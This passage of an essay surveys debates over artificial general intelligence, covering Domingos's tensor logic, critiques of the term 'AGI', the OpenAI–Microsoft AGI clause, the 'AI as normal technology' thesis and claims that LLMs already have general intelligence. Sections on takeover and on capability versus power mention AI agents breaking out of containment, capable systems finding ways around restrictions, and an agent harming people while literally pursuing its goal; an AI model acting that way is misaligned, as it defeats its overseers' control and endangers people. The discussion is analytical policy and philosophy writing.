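In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) proposes a programming language that is supposed to provide one. It starts from the observation that a logical rule and a step in a neural network are almost the same calculation. His example is the rule that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z:

$$\text{Aunt}(x,z) \leftarrow \text{Sister}(x,y),\ \text{Parent}(y,z)$$

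To turn this into arithmetic, write the facts as tables of ones and zeros. (A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions.) $S_{xy}$ is 1 if x is y's sister and 0 if not, and $P_{yz}$ is 1 if y is z's parent and 0 if not. The rule becomes

$$A_{xz} = H\left(\sum_y S_{xy}P_{yz}\right)$$

where $H$ is a step function that turns any positive number into 1 and anything else into 0.

Take an unusual family. Ann has a half-brother, Bob, through her father and a half-sister, Carol, through her mother. Bob and Carol are not related to each other, and they have a son, Dan. Carol also has a daughter, Ella, from an earlier marriage. Finn lives next door. Ann is the sister of both Bob and Carol, so her row in the sister table is (1, 1). The parent table is:

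| | Dan | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Dan, the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2, because Ann is his aunt in two ways. For Ella it is (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and for Finn it is 0. The step function turns these sums into 1, 1 and 0, so Ann is aunt to Dan and Ella but not to Finn.

A layer of a neural network also multiplies numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The main difference is that its numbers need not be 0 or 1. Programmers could therefore write rules and networks in the same language, and a program could learn rules much as a network learns its weights if programmers replaced some of the ones and zeros with adjustable numbers, used a smooth curve instead of the step function, and trained it as usual. Domingos writes out a whole transformer in about a dozen such equations.

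The language also supports analogy. Each object gets a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training gives similar objects similar lists. Information about one drug can then partly carry over to a similar drug. A parameter that Domingos also calls temperature controls how freely this happens. At zero, he writes, each object counts only as itself, and the program draws only conclusions that follow from its facts and rules. He suggested to Machine Learning Street Talk that a program could begin at a high temperature, where loose analogies would supply creativity, the easier part, and narrow an enormous search. It could then cool down until it had a proof, with deduction supplying reliability, the harder part.

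The formula in the paper needs a small correction to do this. It applies the curve $1/(1+e^{-x/T})$ to each similarity $x$, where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the curve sends every positive similarity to 1, so two drugs with a similarity of only 0.3 would count as the same drug. If full similarity is 1, subtracting a cut-off just below 1 from every similarity fixes this. Comparing tensor logic with LLMs "at temperature zero" is also a little misleading, because the LLM setting controls randomness in word choice and doesn't affect what counts as similar.

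Even with the repair, the guarantee covers only the reasoning. When one of the programme's hosts pointed out that a deductive system can start from a bad model of the world, Domingos agreed that false premises would lead to false conclusions and that finding true premises was a different problem. If someone wrongly enters Finn as Carol's son, the program will still deduce that Ann is his aunt. Much office work consists mostly of extracting true facts and sensible rules from messy documents. LLMs are fairly good at this, unlike the logic programs of the 1980s.

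Domingos's paper contains no experiments, but *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) describes some small ones by other researchers. The equations gave exactly the same answers as logical rules on a task that requires following chains of relations, such as working out everyone's ancestors from a list of parents. On FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts with some removed for the program to predict, the method scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 means that it always ranks the right answer first. (Always ranking it third would score 0.33.) The researchers were checking that the idea works, not trying to beat the best existing methods. The results support the mathematics, but the experiments are much too small to show that tensor logic could replace LLMs or make them reliable. Domingos calls tensor logic scaffolding for the master algorithm, which he said he intended to produce soon.

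### The missing discovery after 2026

Domingos has never given a date for the discovery. In an interview with National Geographic (2015), he said that somebody could find the master algorithm tomorrow or it could take hundreds of years, though his gut feeling was that it would happen "in our lifetime". In 2021 he told ITIF that AI had come a thousand miles and had a million more to go. He thought it would need "a hundred Newtons", but said a fairly simple learning algorithm might turn up within ten years and get most of the way. His view leaves open the possibility of AGI in the near future, but makes it depend on a discovery that nobody can forecast.

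Domingos said this before the mathematical results of 2026, so we can't tell from it whether they have changed his mind. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Even so, his 2018 claim that deep learning is not good at reasoning is out of date.

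The ceiling he described in 2021 is harder to judge, because he limited the claim to deep learning as it existed then. Without a master algorithm, developers have since trained models at length to reason in steps and connected them to tools. Domingos was right that more of the same would not be enough if these count as new techniques, but if they are just more deep learning, the ceiling is at least much higher than he thought.

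People can also trust the proof because a separate program checked every step by strict deduction, which is the sort of guarantee Domingos wants. He has complained that systems made by joining neural and symbolic modules often have the shortcomings of both, but here a loose combination was good enough. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, since no existing program can check a medical diagnosis in the same way.

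In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues said they would start to worry once AI solved major mathematical problems and AI agents broke out of containment to pursue strange goals. He thinks both have now happened, and he is impatient with sceptics who respond by choosing a new threshold. Domingos can best avoid this criticism by saying in advance what AI will be unable to do until somebody makes the missing discovery, and his best candidate is guaranteed reliability outside mathematics.

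### Why he does not fear a takeover

Connor Leahy, who campaigns about the dangers of AI, said on a television programme that it might doom humanity within a year. Asked to respond on the same programme, in TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, Domingos argued that AI is a tool and not an existential threat. He thinks people project emotions and a will to power onto machines, which don't need a will to solve hard problems. In Scientific American, he wrote that AI is no more likely to turn on people than your hand is to slap you. He is more worried about criminals and authoritarian governments that use AI against people. He also expects progress to level off eventually, because the laws of physics limit how powerful any computer can be.

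Domingos told ITIF that people could easily control even a system much more intelligent than themselves, because they would set its goals. He compared this to the way genes control the animals they build while understanding nothing about them. People could also check the system's results, since many problems in AI are far easier to check than to solve. For example, finding a route through fifty cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres might take an immense search, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.

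But a system can do harm while pursuing the goal that people gave it. Domingos himself warns that AI systems are liable to take instructions too literally, and advises thinking twice before telling a self-driving car to get you to the airport on time at all costs. A car following that instruction could run somebody over without having a will of its own. His comparison with genes is not reassuring either, because natural selection favoured genes that made people reproduce, and people still invented contraception.

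Checking helps only when people know exactly what to check for. They can check a route's length by adding up distances, but no test that simple will show that a large computer program has no security holes or that a business plan has no bad side effects. Agents also act as they go, so they may do damage before anyone checks. And people don't simply program an LLM agent's goals, as they do with a route finder. Training shapes how the agent behaves, and instructions in ordinary language leave out a lot.

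A more intelligent car would probably know what its passenger really meant, as Domingos could answer, but knowing what people want is different from acting on it, and a more capable system can also find more ways around a restriction. These objections defeat his claim that control is easy, but they do not show that a takeover is likely, since a system would also have to be able to overcome people trying to stop it. Present systems may well be too limited for that, but Domingos cannot rely on their limits for long, because he wants to remove them. According to UW CSE, he and his colleague Dan Weld did accept in 2015 that AI with "multipurpose intelligence" would need safeguards.

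### Domingos and Dignum

Domingos and Dignum both see AI as a tool for extending what people can do, and think that fears of a takeover come from treating machines as if they had human motives. They are more concerned about the people who control AI. Both also dislike opaque systems, but Dignum is more willing to give up some performance for transparency, whereas Domingos hopes new inventions will make that trade-off unnecessary.

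Domingos and Dignum disagree about whether a machine could ever have general intelligence. In terms of Dignum's comparison with aeroplanes, Domingos thinks intelligence is like flying, which a machine can do, and not like laying eggs. Dignum thinks intelligence is collective and that searching for one all-purpose machine is a mistake. Her criticism applies more to his master algorithm than to OpenAI's charter, although many different machines could run the same algorithm and work together.

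When an automated decision goes wrong, Domingos tends to want a smarter program, while Dignum tends to ask whether anyone should have automated the decision. They differ similarly on bias. Domingos told ITIF that claims about biased AI were greatly exaggerated, that many studies mistook correlation for causation, and that most systems "cannot possibly be biased" because they have no information about anyone's race or gender. A formula like *y = ax + b*, he said, has no prejudices. But if *x* is the average income of a neighbourhood in a segregated city, the formula can disadvantage one racial group without using any record of race. Whether that is unfair depends on what the formula is for and who chose *x*, and Dignum's account of responsibility starts with those choices.

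New results can also count against Domingos's argument. If a company reached AGI by making today's LLMs bigger, he would have been wrong that a discovery was missing. The same result couldn't count against the part of Dignum's case that rests on "the essence of being", because she could still say that the system understood nothing.

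## The arguments that AGI is a poor concept and AI an ordinary technology

Two other deflationary arguments, unlike Domingos's, are meant to hold no matter what models can do. One is that the term "AGI" is too vague to mark an achievement and mostly serves the people who use it. The other is that AI, however capable, changes society only as fast as people can reorganise their work and laws around it, as they had to with electricity.

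### A vague word and the people who use it

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that "AGI" doesn't refer to any particular technology that will soon exist. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no one-sentence definition of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. Hanna and Bender think such talk is meant to inspire awe, and that "AI" did too until marketers overused it.

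Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI helps executives raise billions from investors and, more alarmingly, from the public, while avoiding accountability. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Anyone who accepts this has an excuse to ignore the emissions now, and will have nobody to blame if AGI is never built. Hanna and Bender say that similar promises helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise asking anyone who talks about AGI which social or political problems they want to paper over.

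That is a sensible question to ask of someone who wants money or an exemption from the law, but the answer can't show whether AGI is coming. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and the drug may still work. The profit is a reason to have someone else run the trial. Companies can also have an interest in playing AI down, since one that wants to avoid safety rules may prefer legislators to think AI is unremarkable. And the charge is damning only if the promises are false. To show that they are, Hanna and Bender claim that chatbots are proficient at only one thing, predicting words. Their argument therefore depends, more than it seems to, on what models can do.

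Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI contains a value judgement. Their argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad motives, and the tests people have proposed support it. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar would ask whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, would ask whether it can go into an average American home and make coffee. Nearly every adult could pass the coffee test but hardly any could pass the money test, so Suleyman and Bhaskar are measuring an ability that most people lack. The choice of test also influences what researchers build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard these value judgements as a defect, but they object when companies treat them as technical matters, and they want the people affected to have a say.

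The critics' own comparison with health limits how much follows from the role of values in defining AGI. Health is also partly a matter of values, and people can disagree about whether a contented man with one leg is in perfect health while agreeing that he is recovering from pneumonia. A vague term can also describe a real change. Historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but it transformed how people lived.

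### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on the word "AGI" because of a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its partner and investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onwards. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a commentary on the end of the clause, the original terms let OpenAI's board decide on its own whether AGI had been achieved.

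The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle a dispute of that size. In December 2024 the press reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test measures profit rather than capability, so a system that cured malaria but earned nothing would not count as AGI.

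OpenAI (2025) announced another agreement with Microsoft that October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Six months later the companies dropped the idea. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider.

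This history supports Hanna and Bender's argument, because for a time the test of AGI was whether certain investors could get their money. It doesn't prove that AGI is a myth. Contracts and laws often use crude substitutes for real things that are hard to verify. Many countries let people vote at 18 because officials can't measure maturity, but maturity still exists. The two companies stopped using AGI as a trigger and replaced it with calendar dates. Narayanan and Kapoor would advise everyone else to do much the same.

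### How AI reaches the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than something like a new species, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offer their view as a description, a prediction and a recommendation, and facts can refute only the first two.

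The essay separates the invention of AI methods from the development of applications and from their adoption. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, divides adoption into an early stage and a later stage of adaptation. In programming, the chain runs roughly like this:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | LLMs get better at writing code | Computing costs, data that can only come from real-world use, researchers crowding into popular ideas |
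| Applications | Companies build coding agents | Making a product reliable enough and fitting it to a particular kind of work |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn when to trust the agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Laws, institutions and the need for many people to change together |

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan explained why progress at one stage may do little for the next. Early factories ran on one massive steam engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam boilers with electric generators and left the rest of the factory as it was, which didn't work. The gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and lay out the whole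 factory around an assembly line. That took 40 years, and employers also had to change how they trained and hired workers. A better generator would not have shortened this process much.

He applies the same reasoning to software engineering. People first decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. If agents do that third ten times faster, a 30-week project still takes 21 weeks, with one week for the code and 20 for everything else. Even if the code took no time, the project would be finished only 1.5 times as fast.

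When work becomes cheaper, demand for it can also grow. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2025, reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

If AI speeds up the other two thirds as well, so that every part is ten times faster, the 30-week project takes three weeks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. The proposed method is to pay people to let a company record them doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. This is how the imaginary Clerk got its skills. If the method works for every task,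 no bottleneck remains for people to move to.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers. The first is that people are hard to overtake because they move to tasks that machines haven't taken over yet and use AI to do them better. The second is that some tasks will stay with people because society won't let machines do them. No hospital should allow an AI to run large medical experiments on patients by its own authority, however good it is at research. The second answer is stronger, since it would hold even against a machine that could do everything. But it relies on people following the recommendation to keep such decisions from AI, and a firm whose rivals let AI decide more may find that hard to do.

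### Why they deny that AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an obvious endpoint, because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed the world immediately. They expect that AGI will have no obvious endpoint and will not change the world immediately.

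Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some, like OpenAI's, depend on a system's effect on the world. Nobody can test for that in a laboratory, because it depends on which products companies build and what the law allows. Others require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe and which AI may not need to transform an economy. The most common kind relies on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after its effects had spread, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

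They also argue that being first in an international AI race would bring a country little lasting advantage, because the knowledge needed to build models spreads between countries within months. A country gains more by using AI well throughout its economy, which takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a single milestone for AGI is convincing, but it doesn't cover every threshold. A bank that learns that a new model can find vulnerabilities in its software should not wait to see how the model is adopted. They partly accept this. In a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they described plans for an early-warning system that would detect when agents cross "capability thresholds" for large effects in particular fields. So they think some milestones are worth watching for, provided they are precisely defined.

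### Capability and power

Part of the fear about AGI is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be impossible to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses capability, the ability to solve given tasks correctly, with power, the ability to change the world. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model. One drafts payments for an accountant to approve, and the other can log in to the company's bank account and send them. The copies are equally capable, but the second has much more power because the company gave it access to the account.

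Narayanan and Kapoor criticise Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for mixing abilities with permissions in his definition of "powerful AI". It lists abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and permissions, such as ordering materials and giving directions to people. Companies and governments can withhold the permissions however much the abilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without oversight because it would cost them money, and want regulation where that incentive is too weak.

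The distinction between power and capability is useful, but it is less clean than their argument requires. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan calls the environment around an AI system "something that we control". But a model that is good enough at finding flaws in software may not need a password to get into a system, and Aaronson lists agents breaking out of containment among the things that have already happened. Outside limits can still work, but they get harder to secure as the system gets more capable, so people can't set its power entirely separately from its capability.

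Misuse is a further difficulty. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow so far, since American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, but he thinks the cyber and biological risks may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or change the law. They argue instead that defenders can use AI too and that society can become more resilient. Someone could therefore accept their economic argument and still be very worried about what a new model will soon let criminals do.

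### Has adoption been slow?

The most obvious objection to a forecast of decades is that people have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and more than a billion people now use AI. The companies that build agents also use them heavily. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Anthropic's securities filing.

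Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but these uses included transcribing their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT's first two months brought in curious people, and the next 100 million users apparently took about a year.

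They are right that a count of users can't show whether work has changed, since it includes someone who asks for a birthday poem once a month. But their figures are now old, and the figure on thinking models is weaker evidence than they suggest. By their own account, use of those models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically in 2025. A single product change removed much of an obstacle that had seemed to reflect slow human habits. Some other delays can also be removed this way, while others depend on training people or rewriting laws. Their forecast of decades holds only if most of the important delays are slow to overcome.

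The laboratories are unusual because the people who use the agents there also build them and can change their own procedures within days. Even so, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Narayanan said in July that coding agents had spread particularly fast, but that even software firms had not really begun the last stage, reorganising around them. Nobody can tell from the first few years of fast adoption whether that reorganisation will take five years or thirty.

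### What they say about the systems of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect progress to stall. They wrote in their guide that neither the disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They criticise both people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know whether the trials can safely be made faster.

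In his keynote, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, once people have dealt with the obstacles that come after model development. This follows from his own argument that the transformation does not depend on the next model, even though it sounds like a concession to the substantialists.

One obstacle to adoption is that the models themselves are unreliable. Suppose two agents each score 70% on an ordinary test. The first always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a firm can give it those and have people do the rest. The second has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so the chance that it gets the same one right five times in a row is only about 17%. Narayanan's team measured consistency, along with how well agents handle small changes, recognise their own mistakes and avoid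 disasters. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability explains some of the delay in adoption, but better models could shorten that part of it.

His team also tests whether agents can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment based on two unpublished papers. The researchers gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are a small sample, but the design is good because the agents could not look up the answers and the graders knew the problems thoroughly. Narayanan also told his audience that LLMs seemed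 nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later, and his judgement now looks too confident, even allowing for his view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

Several critics think the word "normal" is the problem. Zuckerman is deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried by the label, and Watters's talk on AI in education, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), rejects it outright. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is not normal technology* makes a more serious objection to the reasoning. It grants that the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Gradual change can still be disruptive, as when a slowly rising flood forces people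 to leave their homes.

Narayanan and Kapoor have named one development that could prove them wrong, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human help. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was taking it seriously and said it was achievable in the laboratory but would not immediately put people out of work. A system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for a ten-year drug trial, but it could write better software or run a company's accounts without that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a system arrives.

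## The argument that general intelligence is already here

Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in a sense, but he was talking about what existing models could do to the economy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the claim about the models themselves. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, they argue that current LLMs have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and the three co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and data science.

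### From people to machines

Chen and colleagues start with how people judge each other's intelligence. An employer can't look inside a job applicant's head to check that she understands things, so he talks to her and sees how well she solves some problems. No single answer proves that she is intelligent, but after enough good answers on enough different subjects, the best explanation is that she is. Chen and colleagues say the same kind of evidence should count for a machine. In their view, there is already more of it for LLMs than anyone asks of a person, so LLMs are intelligent too.

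They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then describe it as having enough breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning doing well in them. They don't say exactly how much is enough, because they think any line would be arbitrary. Clear cases still give a rough idea, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

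Erika Johnson, writing about the commentary for the University of California, lists four things that general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields. It doesn't require universal ability, since no one person can do every cognitive task, and people still count as intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. A generally intelligent system also need not work like a human brain, which is only one possible design, or be superintelligent. Chen and colleagues also reject profit as a standard, a position that would rule out the $100 billion test in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft.

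They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks. The second, expert level includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly anyone achieves. In February they judged that LLMs had reached the first two levels. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November comes close to the third, although people supplied the initial strategies.

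Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Chen and colleagues assume that people do have general intelligence, as they think Turing would have assumed, and set aside the view that nobody has it. Someone who holds that view could accept the comparison and still deny that AGI exists. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have made this assumption, because Turing's paper asks whether machines can think and hardly mentions intelligence after the title. Easwaran's point is fair, but the argument doesn't depend on Turing's view.

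### What the Turing test measured

The best-known evidence for the lowest level comes from the same university. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who worked on the commentary.) Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. The interrogator messaged the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human, how sure they were, and why.

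Some of the models got only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, which told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words, and didn't know a great deal about the world. Over 1,023 games, the interrogators chose the machine as the human this often:

| System | Chosen as the human |
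|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four, significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost to the real person nearly two times in three. The model was just as intelligent in both cases, so the difference came from instructions about style.

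The interrogators' questions are another reason not to treat the result as a measure of intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. They add that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person each time. That is true, but a person doesn't show much intelligence by making small talk for five minutes either.

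*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports an experiment with no time limit, in which only one participant mistook the LLM for a human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which suggests that short limits help machines pass. But the study came out before GPT-4.5, so the result may be due to the model as well as the lack of a time limit.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that earlier chatbots reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. This objection is partly met by the fact that the judges who tested ELIZA here usually spotted it as a simple chatbot. Even without the Turing test, Chen and colleagues would lose only the lowest of their levels and would keep the stronger evidence of expert performance.

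### The version of 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the bolder claim that people will look back on that year's much weaker models as the first examples of AGI. They admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but compared them to ENIAC. That 1945 computer was slow and unreliable by later standards, yet it is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

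Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the models general partly because they covered many topics, tasks and languages, and handled images and sound as well as text. Their most interesting evidence was that a model could often do a task it hadn't been trained to do if a user described it. One of their examples was finding "equiantonyms", which they defined as opposites with the same number of letters, like "fast" and "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the text it is given. A chess program can't do this, however well it plays chess. So they had a good case that the models were general, but a much weaker case that the models performed well. Chen and colleagues require depth as well as breadth, and in 2026 they had far better evidence that models had both.

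Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested four reasons why people refused to admit that AGI had arrived: healthy doubts about the tests, attachment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about the tests bear on whether AGI has arrived. The other three are motives, which don't settle the question any more than the AI companies' profits do in Hanna and Bender's argument. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, argued against their essay in a similarly unfair way by placing it in a long line of breathless predictions, since earlier mistakes don't show that this claim was wrong.

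In 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to all the others. But people can lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage and still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. Language still gives access only to tasks that someone can put into words or hand to another program. A nurse who turns a patient in bed without hurting him may not be able to explain how she does it. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had more carefully limited their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in language.

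Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By Chen's standard, Goertzel has nearly conceded that Astra is generally intelligent, because a system that can do most of what he can do already far exceeds what that standard requires.

A week after Musser's article, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Agüera y Arcas's claims that AGI came with language and that it has yet to come are consistent only if "AGI" means something different in each. The second meaning is closer to what Dignum calls the intelligence of cooperation, and it requires more than one competent mind.

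### The main objections and their answers

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The most familiar is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson notes that this objection includes a testable prediction, that LLMs must fail on truly new problems.

In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, several contributors put the prediction in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. A model interpolates when it fills a gap between examples it has seen, and extrapolates when it goes beyond them. One contributor could easily imagine an LLM writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has seen both, but saw no reason to expect original proofs. AI systems have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that prediction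 was wrong. Another contributor replied more generally that a new text differs from the training texts in so many ways that it nearly always lies outside them in some respect. Almost everything an LLM does with new material then counts as extrapolation, so the distinction is of little use. These replies defeat the prediction but not the claim that LLMs lack understanding, which someone could maintain whatever problems LLMs solve.

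Other critics say that LLMs have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. For example, if someone asks what would happen to the food in her fridge after a week in a cupboard in July, an LLM will answer that the milk would go off and the mustard would probably be fine. On Daily Nous, Ali Hasan pointed out that Chen and colleagues' reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which they don't address. The man in the room could pass out the correct answer about the milk without knowing that it was about milk. Their reply therefore works if a world model is an ability, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the words have to mean something to the system.

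Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, raised a related problem about what text leaves out. Judges write their opinions as if the law alone decided the case, but Leiter thinks some of them also rely on politics or economic policy and don't say so. He reported that law professors find LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, and he thinks this is because the LLMs have read only the official reasons. One contributor replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a brilliant foreigner who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake.

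Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Will Conner complained on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and acted in the world, with technical help. He said the serious version of the objection is that an intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it must have limbs. This is a better objection, but it has less force against today's agents than against a chatbot. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else is getting feedback and adapting to it, if only within a computer.

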